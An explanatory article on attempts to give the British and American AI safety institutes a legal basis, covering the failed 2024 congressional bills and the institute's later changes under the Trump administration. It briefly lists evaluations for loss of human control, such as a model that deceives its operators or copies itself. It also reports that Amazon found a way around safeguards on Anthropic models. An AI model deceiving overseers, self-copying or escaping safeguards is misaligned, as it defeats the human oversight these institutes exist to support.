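# Attempts to give government AI safety institutes a statutory basis

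## What a statutory basis is, and how the two institutes began without one

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and researches how to make those systems safer. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Both governments used executive powers they already had, and neither Parliament nor Congress passed a law to create the institutes. Members of Congress have since tried to write the American institute into law, and British ministers promised a bill in 2024 but have repeatedly put it off.

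A statutory basis, or statutory footing, is a law in which the legislature establishes a public body or gives it any of four things: duties, money, independence or powers. People who call for one do not always mean the same thing, so it helps to distinguish the four.

Legal existence and duties come from a law that creates the body or orders an existing agency to do particular work. Ministers or a president cannot then lawfully abolish the body or end the work without another law. Money and staff come from laws that provide funds, cap them, or let the body hire on special terms. Independence means legal limits on how far a minister or president can direct the body or dismiss its head. Powers over companies are legal obligations on AI developers to report on a model, hand it over for testing or hold back its release. An act can give an institute a name and a list of tasks but leave it with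 no budget, a director whom the minister can dismiss at will, and no powers over companies.

### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a team that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and started with £100 million, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September.

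In law, the Taskforce was part of the department, although Hogarth described it as a start-up inside government. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answered for its spending, and the Treasury's usual controls and the department's rules on conflicts of interest applied. The team differed in its political backing. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Such backing can get researchers hired quickly, but it lasts only while the Prime Minister remains interested.

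In November, as Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute that day. The research team moved into the new institute. The Taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the department's policy staff. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

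The department gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The evaluations were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to criminals or to makers of biological and chemical weapons;
- harm to society, for instance through manipulation or bias;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
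- loss of human control, for instance through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The founding paper proposed no legislation. It promised priority use of public supercomputers and described an institution for the long term. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024. It had more than 30 when it published its *Fourth progress report* that May, ahead of the Seoul summit.

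### The American institute

The American institute began with an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce guidelines through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. The guidelines were to cover evaluating AI for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to include procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST was also to help make testing environments available.

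None of those instructions mentioned a safety institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the same week, in the press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), that it would set one up through NIST to support its duties under the order. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, later named Elizabeth Kelly its first director.

So the institute existed because a department had chosen it as a means of carrying out a president's instruction, not because an act of Congress required it. The Center for AI Policy, in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, warned that the department could change the institute's scope, or close it, as easily as it had created it. The group was campaigning for a law, but its legal point is hard to dispute. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced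 Artificial Intelligence*, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

On 29 August 2024, while the order was still in force, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set out a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, whereas the British team so far had only a public pledge of access. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

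The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could have stopped supplying models without breaking the law. NIST presented the testing as building on Biden's order and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration, and both were tied to his presidency.

### What each institute had at the start

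The British institute began without a statutory basis of its own in any of the four senses. The American institute had some legal existence and some duties through its parent agency, and funding for one year.

The difference in legal existence comes from the two countries' constitutions. British ministers can generally do anything that legislation does not forbid or limit. They can also use common law powers, which do not come from an act of Parliament. Fairbrother, the Treasury's Officer of Accounts, restated the rule in 2026 guidance. Sunak's government therefore needed no act to found the institute, and a later government would need none to merge, redirect or close it.

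An American agency, by contrast, may perform only functions for which it has statutory authority in some form, as Saturno (2023) explained in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide for members of Congress. NIST had such authority under a section of the U.S. Code dating from January 2021, which obliges the agency to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to support a framework for managing its risks. The section also lets NIST's director support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, set up testbeds and sign cooperative agreements.

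That section requires NIST to work on standards (it "shall") but only permits its director to do most of what a testing institute does (the director "may"). A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, directs NIST to keep supporting AI development, including by expanding its scientific staff, but leaves open how the agency should organise that staff. Congress had thus authorised the institute's work without requiring the institute to exist, so a Commerce Secretary could close it while NIST continued to meet its legal duties.

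The distinction between an authorization and an appropriation recurs in every American bill on the subject. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or programme and may set a ceiling on its funding. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, usually for a year. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require Congress to pass the authorization first. If Congress appropriates money for something it never authorized, the agency may lawfully spend it, and the appropriation in effect serves as the authorization. Congress can also authorize a body and give it no money. The body then keeps its legal duties but may have no means of carrying them out. Under House practice, an executive order does not count as an authorization unless it derives from a statute.

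The American institute got its money by appropriation alone. The spending law for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. (The Center for AI Policy called this sum "authorized", but it was appropriated.) For the same year, the U.S. Code authorized $85.18 million for all of NIST's work under the Code's AI section, but that figure was only a ceiling. The last authorization in the series was $93.7 million, for fiscal year 2025.

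In Britain, Parliament votes money to departments each year through a Supply and Appropriation Act. According to the UK government's *Supply Estimates* (2026), most departmental spending is also authorised by a specific act, but some kinds may rest on the yearly act alone. The institute had no act of its own. Beyond the yearly vote, it had only a ministerial promise to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. No law bound later ministers to keep the promise. Even so, the initial £100 million was far more than Congress provided for the US institute, which had a firmer legal footing around it. The two sums cover different periods and are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that early funding depended more on political interest than on legal form.

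Neither institute had any legal independence. British ministers answered to Parliament for the institute's work, and its external board could only advise. The British founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but this meant independence from companies and gave no protection against ministers. The American institute was part of an agency within a government department, and the head of that department picked its director.

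Neither institute could compel a developer to do anything. According to the British paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It needed access to developers' models to do its work, and it relied on their goodwill to get it. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had pledged to give the Taskforce access, and the government could say only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

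Biden's order did contain one compulsory element. It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to have the Commerce Secretary require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the results of their red-team tests. Until the Secretary set another threshold, the duty applied chiefly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Secretary, not the institute, held this power, and it covered information about the models rather than the models themselves. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, found that as of June 2025 Congress had enacted no law giving any agency broad authority to regulate AI.

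### How a bill becomes law in each country

A bill to give the American institute a statutory basis can stall at many points in Congress. After a member of the House or Senate introduces it, it goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair chooses which bills to take up, and committees receive far more than they can consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. A chosen bill may get a hearing and then a markup, where the committee amends it and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

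Many bills that pass a committee markup never get a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule, and most bills that reach the floor go through a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a simple majority cannot normally end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president must then sign it or let it become law unsigned, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. Otherwise the bill dies, and its sponsors must introduce a new one.

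Sponsors can get a small bill past the queue by attaching it to a large one that Congress is likely to pass. Senate rules make this easier because they mostly don't require an amendment to concern the same subject as the bill it amends. NIST's AI mission became law this way. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and the one for fiscal year 2021 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as one of its divisions.

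In Britain the decisive choice comes earlier, when ministers decide which bills to introduce. Each session of Parliament, normally about a year long, opens with the King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out. It lists the bills ministers intend to introduce. A government bill then goes through a debate on its principles, called second reading, a detailed examination in committee and further stages in both Houses. Governments usually have a majority in the Commons, and the last government bill defeated at second reading was in 1986, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. The main risk to a bill that ministers support is therefore that they never introduce it.

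Ministers can legally introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech. The Institute for Government's *King's Speech* explains that the speech usually mentions unnamed "other measures" to keep that option open. But a government uses the speech to commit itself publicly to a programme for the session, and a bill left out of it lacks that commitment. King's Speeches can also be far apart. The one on 7 November 2023, days after the institute's launch, opened the last session before a general election. The first session after that election ran for almost two years, so there was no King's Speech in 2025.

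## The US bills of 2024 and why they did not pass

In 2024 a committee in each chamber of Congress approved a bill to write the American institute into law. Neither bill got a vote of the full House or Senate, and both expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Both were modest bills that would have kept the institute inside NIST, left testing voluntary and given no official any new power over AI developers.

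### The Senate bill

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024 with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. The bill's final printing lists nine sponsors: four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. They included Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and two conservative Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker.

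The committee dropped the bill from a markup in May, according to *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper. It approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to its record of the *Executive Session* (2024). The approved version, a complete replacement text by Cantwell and Young, gave the institute a narrower job than the April version had.

The April text gave the head of NIST a year to set up an AI Safety Institute with its own director. The director could hire as many full-time staff as they thought appropriate, sign contracts and accept gifts. The institute would research how to measure a model's safety and capabilities, run regular evaluations with partners, and develop ways for agencies to track harm from AI systems.

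The July text shortened the deadline to 90 days, but it left out the separate director, the open-ended hiring power and the tracking of harm. It reduced the mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The institute's functions were to:

- assess AI systems, using public information or information that companies volunteered;
- support red-teaming, and coordinate with allies on facilities for testing;
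- publish tools and guidelines to help developers find weaknesses in the systems they use for training;
- set up "blue-teaming", in which testers examine a system's defences and suggest repairs;
- develop ways to detect and label AI-generated content;
- catalogue, test and develop methods for evaluating AI;
- work with counterpart institutes abroad.

Both versions would also have created a programme of testbeds, facilities where government and private researchers could test AI systems. Its priorities included autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and it could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. The April text put the institute's director in charge of these tests, under the head of NIST. The July text put the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary jointly in charge, and ended the programme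 after seven years but set no end date for the institute.

The bill authorized no money for the institute, but it would have helped with recruitment. NIST has a special power to appoint technical experts outside the normal hiring process, and the bill would have raised the limit from 15 experts to 30 and kept the power in force until the end of 2035. The limit covered only these special appointments, so NIST could still have hired other people through the normal process. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, incorrectly treated the 30 as a limit on the safety institute's whole staff.

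The bill would have exempted anything a company considered confidential from freedom-of-information requests, and only the company and the safety institute could have seen it. The Future of Life Institute accepted this secrecy as a fair condition of voluntary access but wanted an exception for national security. Read literally, the clause would have stopped the safety institute from showing the Defense Department a company's confidential evidence that its model was dangerous. The safety institute could have shared only aggregated information that did not identify its source.

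### Amendments in the Senate committee

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. He had filed dozens of amendments before the markup, according to an industry source cited in Axios's *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and in the "AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles the White House published in 2022. The amendment would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

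At the markup, Cruz tried to strike the section that established the institute and to stop the president from regulating AI without explicit authority from an act of Congress. Both attempts failed, and DLA Piper noted that the committee's votes against Republican amendments split mostly along party lines.

The committee did accept several other amendments, and the Future of Life Institute found four of them in the revised text. Two came from Cruz. One of his would have ordered the president to issue a directive within seven days forbidding federal agencies to promote any of 13 listed concepts. Nine of the concepts concerned race and sex in general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The other four concerned AI. Agencies would have been barred from recommending that developers design systems to prevent unequal effects on protected groups, adjust their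 data for that purpose, or assess such effects before release. They would also have been barred from promoting reviews of developers' data for what an agency defined as bias or misinformation.

This amendment would have applied to every federal agency, not only the institute, and covered guidance as well as rules. It would also have restricted the institute's own work. A voluntary NIST guideline recommending that developers check a hiring model for racial bias, for example, would probably have broken the directive. The April bill had listed bias among the things to measure in voluntary model tests, but the July text had already dropped that list.

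Cruz's other successful amendment required contractors, consultants and visiting fellows to certify, before working on AI for an agency under the act, that they would perform no inherently governmental function. The head of the agency had to certify this too. Inspectors general would audit these arrangements every year, including who paid the experts. The Future of Life Institute warned that the rule could put off researchers whom the government needed. That was a real drawback for an institute that hoped to borrow expertise from industry and universities, although disclosing who pays a visiting expert is a reasonable safeguard against conflicts of interest.

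Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, added a provision barring China from the bill's planned coalition on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that China had met its World Trade Organization commitments. Young added a provision creating a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money for NIST. The head of NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million of NIST's own funds to the foundation each year.

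### The House bill

House Republican leaders had signalled in June that they did not want new AI agencies. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (2024), House Republicans would reject bills that set up agencies, required licences or spent money on research and development. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, said in Fox News' *'No consensus'* that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, had made clear his position on new federal agencies and bureaucracy. Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, replied that he was surprised at "how unfamiliar" Scalise was with its work.

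Obernolte and Lieu introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) on 9 September. Their original co-sponsors were Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the chair and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee. The committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote two days later, according to Tech Policy Press's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

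The bill called the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so the word "safety" survived only in the description of its work. The head of NIST, or someone that official chose, would be its director. The centre's possible activities included:

- evaluating what AI systems can and cannot do over time;
- researching methods of measurement, including red-teaming, to support voluntary standards;
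- helping federal agencies manage AI risks;
- working with allies and international standards bodies;
- coordinating federal research on AI reliability and safety.

The bill also required NIST to study risks over several timescales, assess how people might use AI to threaten national or economic security, and avoid duplicating its laboratories' existing work.

The sponsors authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025, the same amount Congress had appropriated for the institute in 2024, and named no figure for later years. The whole section would expire after six years. They left the limit on special technical appointments at 15 and extended NIST's power to make such appointments by two years, to 2029 according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for H.R. 9497 (2024).

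The bill gave NIST no new enforcement authority, gave no other agency any regulatory authority, and required no company to share data. It also barred every federal, state, local and tribal body from using information that a company had given NIST under the bill to regulate that company. The Future of Life Institute called this clause "highly risky", because it would apply even if the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action. The clause was clearly meant to encourage companies to hand over unreleased models by ensuring that the results couldn't lead to an order against them. But it had a serious drawback, because NIST could learn that a model was dangerous while every regulator in the country had to find the evidence some other way.

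### How the two bills compared

| Part of a statutory basis | Senate bill, as approved in committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence and duties | NIST must create the institute within 90 days, with a list of required functions and no end date | NIST must create the centre if Congress provides money; most activities are optional; the law expires after six years |
| Money and staff | No sum for the institute; special appointments at NIST rise from 15 to 30, until the end of 2035 | $10 million for one year; NIST keeps its 15 special appointments until 2029 |
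| Independence | None; the text does not say who leads the institute | None; the head of NIST or a designee is director |
| Powers over companies | None | None; regulators may not use a company's information against it |

The Senate bill would have given its institute a firmer legal basis than the House bill gave its centre, because it used "shall" both for creating the institute and for carrying out its functions. The House bill made the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could have passed the act and then prevented the centre from opening by leaving it out of a spending bill. The House bill also used "may" for most of the centre's activities, which would have let a later director drop model evaluations without breaking the law.

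But even the Senate bill defined the institute's duties loosely. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the AI safety institute would be "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" testbeds, and argued that it needed to be able to test models directly. A small office that wrote guidelines and assessed a few public models could probably have met the bill's requirements.

The House bill was slightly better on funding. It authorized one year of money at the existing level, which would not have expanded the institute, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the funds. A yearly report on the centre's budget and priorities would have helped the science committees notice a cut.

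Neither bill protected the institute from its political superiors. The House text did apply NIST's scientific integrity rules to the centre and let staff and outsiders report violations in confidence. This might have exposed interference with a finding, but it would not have stopped a Commerce Secretary from choosing a new director or new priorities.

### Who wanted the bills

The campaign for authorization brought together companies and advocacy groups that often disagree about AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, organised it with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. Two days before the Senate markup, they sent the leaders of the two committees a letter with more than 45 signatories. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists them, including OpenAI,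 Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the consumer group Public Knowledge and several universities.

ITI and ARI (2024) sent a second letter, with more than 60 signatories, to the four party leaders in Congress on 21 October. Google, Anthropic, Intel, Lockheed Martin and the open-source platform Hugging Face had joined by then. The signatories asked the House and Senate to agree on one text by the end of the year and to provide funding as well as a legal basis. Many of the same groups had been asking for funding since April, when more than 80 organisations urged Congress to fund NIST's AI budget request in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

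The signatories argued on grounds of competition as much as safety. They said that other governments were setting up institutes, and that the United States would let them write the rules if it lacked a secure institute. They also said that businesses would adopt AI more readily if industry and government experts worked out voluntary standards together, and that a law would give NIST's role "much needed certainty". In *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Brad Carson, ARI's president, called authorization the most important AI policy Congress could pass before the end of the year.

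### The objections, and how supporters answered them

Cruz made the fullest case against the Senate bill in his opening markup statement, which the committee's Republicans published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He objected partly to the institute's origin in Biden's order, which the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal, and said the bill would write the order's instructions to NIST into law. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted him describing "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big technology companies.

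Cruz's link to Biden's order was fair, since the institute existed to carry it out. Supporters could answer that NIST's work on AI had a basis in a 2020 law, passed before Biden took office. Four of the Senate bill's eight party-affiliated sponsors were also Republicans. Carson described the bill as a way to strengthen an "already existing federal framework".

Cruz also expected voluntary guidance to turn into regulation. He complained that Biden had made NIST guide other agencies and industry on standards for regulating AI, and he saw the bill as a first step towards European rules. He thought NIST's guidance, which already covered misinformation, environmental effects and social bias, showed how far a safety agency's mission could spread. The sponsors replied that everything in the bill was voluntary. Blackburn added that the bill would require a search for regulations that held back AI,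 referring to a report that the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, would have to write.

The texts support the sponsors on the institute's own powers, since neither bill let it issue a binding rule. Cruz's worry about how others might use its work is harder to dismiss, because neither bill would have prevented another agency with its own powers from copying a NIST standard into a regulation. The House clause would have stopped regulators from using a company's own information against it, but left them free to adopt the centre's standards.

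A related fear was that the government would police what AI systems could say. Cruz mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation" or "promoting bias". In his amendment on agency policies, he opposed government review of training data for bias, misinformation or disagreement with official positions. The sponsors could answer this concern more easily than the one about regulation. Their revised text gave the institute no role in judging whether an AI system's statements were true, although it did ask for tools to detect and label synthetic content. The committee went further and wrote a ban into the bill by accepting Cruz's amendment, but this did not win his support.

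Cruz argued that wealthy AI firms exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in the government to write policy, and then applaud the new bureaucracy that results. He said the rules protect those firms from competitors and push innovation to China. He called this regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to control the body meant to oversee it. A senior Republican aide made the same complaint to Axios, pointing to people who had moved from the technology industry into government jobs.

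The list of signatories gives this argument some support, because it included most of the leading American AI developers. But it also included smaller companies, open-source groups and consumer advocates, who would gain little from a law that entrenched the largest firms. The bills also imposed no licence or compulsory test that a start-up might struggle to afford. Large firms were more likely to benefit by influencing voluntary standards, since they have the staff to attend meetings and comment on drafts. The Senate bill required quarterly consultation with a consortium and reserved places in it for companies of all sizes, universities and civil society, which would have reduced that advantage without removing it.

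Cruz dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as theoretical. He accepted that Congress could act on some present dangers, such as cybersecurity weaknesses, but preferred narrow laws like his own Take It Down Act, a bill against non-consensual intimate images, including fake ones. Cybersecurity was also among the testing priorities in the Senate bill. The institute's supporters disagreed with Cruz less about that risk than about whether a permanent public body should look for risks that nobody had yet demonstrated.

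### The attempt to pass a law by the end of the year

By August the bills had little chance of passing on their own, because Congress was about to leave for its summer recess in an election year. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, said that Schumer probably meant to attach AI measures to a must-pass bill. The obvious choice was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that had put NIST's AI mission into law four years earlier.

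The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments to the defence bill on 20 September. According to *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), by the law firm Akin, both parties, the Senate leadership and the relevant committees supported the amendments. Negotiators from the House and Senate would settle the final text, and could consider other additions, in the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

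The effort initially continued after Trump's victory. NOTUS reported in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that Republicans were the most hopeful about a law to make the institute permanent, and that the defence bill was one way to pass it. Obernolte told the outlet that he was "very optimistic".

On 7 December negotiators published the final defence bill, which did not include the institute. The bill contained few of the AI measures that lawmakers had wanted to add, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer had been working on a separate AI package to attach to must-pass legislation, but that deal had also failed.

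The best-documented reason is opposition from a few Senate Republicans. In *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Axios reported that Cruz and a few others had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, citing the bill to authorize the institute as an example. Cruz said that these bills extended the Biden administration's approach to regulation. His objection carried unusual weight because he was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee and about to become its chair, and Akin's description of the September package suggests that an addition needed support from the committee responsible for its subject. Cruz had lost in committee in July, when a majority was enough, but in December a few determined opponents could block the bill.

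Lack of time also mattered, though less directly. Axios reported in July that the committee had postponed its markup several times because of policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts. The House bill was not introduced until September. These delays left the sponsors no realistic chance of separate floor votes, so they needed to attach the bills to must-pass legislation, which required the agreement of people like Cruz.

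Other explanations are more speculative. Scalise's dislike of new agencies might have hurt the bill in the House, but Johnson was still negotiating an AI package months after Scalise had stated his views. The House and Senate texts differed on the institute's name, funding and lifespan, and Cruz's directive on race and sex had been added to the Senate's, but Congress often settles differences of that size when its leaders want a law. Trump's election may have persuaded some Republicans to wait a few weeks for control of the Senate, in the hope of getting a text they liked better. That is plausible, but Cruz had been making the same objections since July, before the result was known.

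Cantwell formally reported her bill to the full Senate on 18 December, and it went onto the calendar, but the Senate never voted on it. The Congressional Budget Office sent the House committee its cost estimate for Obernolte's bill the same day. Cruz took over the Commerce Committee in January 2025. Cantwell and Young did not reintroduce their bill until February 2026, when they rewrote it for the institute, which the Trump administration had renamed.

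## The US institute after January 2025, and what the failed bills would have changed

At the start of 2025, no law required the American institute to exist. On 20 January, President Trump revoked the executive order that the Commerce Department had created the institute to carry out. This did not close the institute, because NIST kept its statutory mission on AI and the money that Congress had appropriated. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could keep the institute, change it or shut it.

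### A new name and mission in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. Press reports later that month described plans to dismiss several hundred probationary employees across NIST. Federal workers have little job protection in their first year or two, and the institute was just over a year old, so many of its specialists were at risk. The reports covered the whole agency, and it is unclear from them how many of the institute's staff left.

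In June, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. He presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under the new name, and credited support from both parties. MacKenzie was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped to organise the 2024 campaign for a law.

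The mission statement supports parts of both accounts. NIST now publishes it on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's name since 2026, but it still opens with the words MacKenzie quoted in June 2025. The institute is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order had also put cybersecurity and biosecurity first, so the institute kept the core of its testing work.

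The statement also gives the institute work that suited the new administration. The institute must compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The statement does not mention bias, labelling AI-generated content or loss of human control over AI.

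The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, added to these duties. It made the institute part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and put it in charge of assessing models for national security risks, Tom's Hardware reported. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, listed its other tasks under the plan: bringing frontier AI expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, continuously monitoring the field, and using its findings to shape international standards. In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST began recruiting for this work through federal jobs and guest research posts, among other routes.

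The institute thus had a president's backing again, but still only through executive action. Trump could withdraw his plan as easily as he had revoked Biden's order.

### Changes of leadership and wider testing in spring 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the institute's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to the company.

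His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to 张's article *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The arrangement became public only in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information.

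In May the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release and to do related research. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce Department told reporters that the institute had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

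Together, the agreements covered five leading American developers, up from two in 2024, and participation was still voluntary. Anthropic took part while it was in court with the same government. It may have wanted one technical office in Washington that would judge its models on evidence, or it may have thought that refusing would make its position worse.

### The June order and the pause on public reports

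On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It also ordered a classified process for measuring what such models could do in cyberattacks. The order put the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of that process and of deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director could decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

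This account of the classified process and the agencies' roles comes from a letter by Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican senator who had amended the Senate bill in 2024. His office published it in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd does not mention CAISI among those who were to do the classified work. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order was assigning a new group to do what CAISI already did.

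The Journal also reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The institute could continue testing and share its findings within government. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, asking them to let it publish again. He argued that published results helped outside researchers, and that the institute had warned businesses away from insecure models through its work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

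The institute still published some research, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), later reported that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August. It also lists guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", open for comment until February 2027. The pause seems to have mainly affected reviews of American models, whose developers grant access in confidence. People outside government could therefore learn more about the institute's view of Chinese models than of the American models that many more of them used.

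### The models held back that summer

The government made its strongest interventions so far against American AI models within weeks of the order. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June Lutnick, at Trump's direction, told Anthropic it would receive a letter imposing export controls. The letter effectively forced Anthropic to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Cybersecurity experts later objected that other leading models had the same weakness.

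Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes it thought had solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient, and the company made more. Agency heads approved these one by one, and the models returned on 1 July.

张 gives CAISI a smaller part than Axios does, saying that it played no central role and that the ban ended when Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. The article is not fully reliable on CAISI, since it calls David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, a former head of the institute. But the two accounts are compatible if CAISI supplied technical judgements and Lutnick made the decisions. Axios relied on one unnamed official, who had a reason to describe the process as orderly and expert. Even in the Axios account, the power to hold back the models came from export-control law and the President, and CAISI had no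 power of its own.

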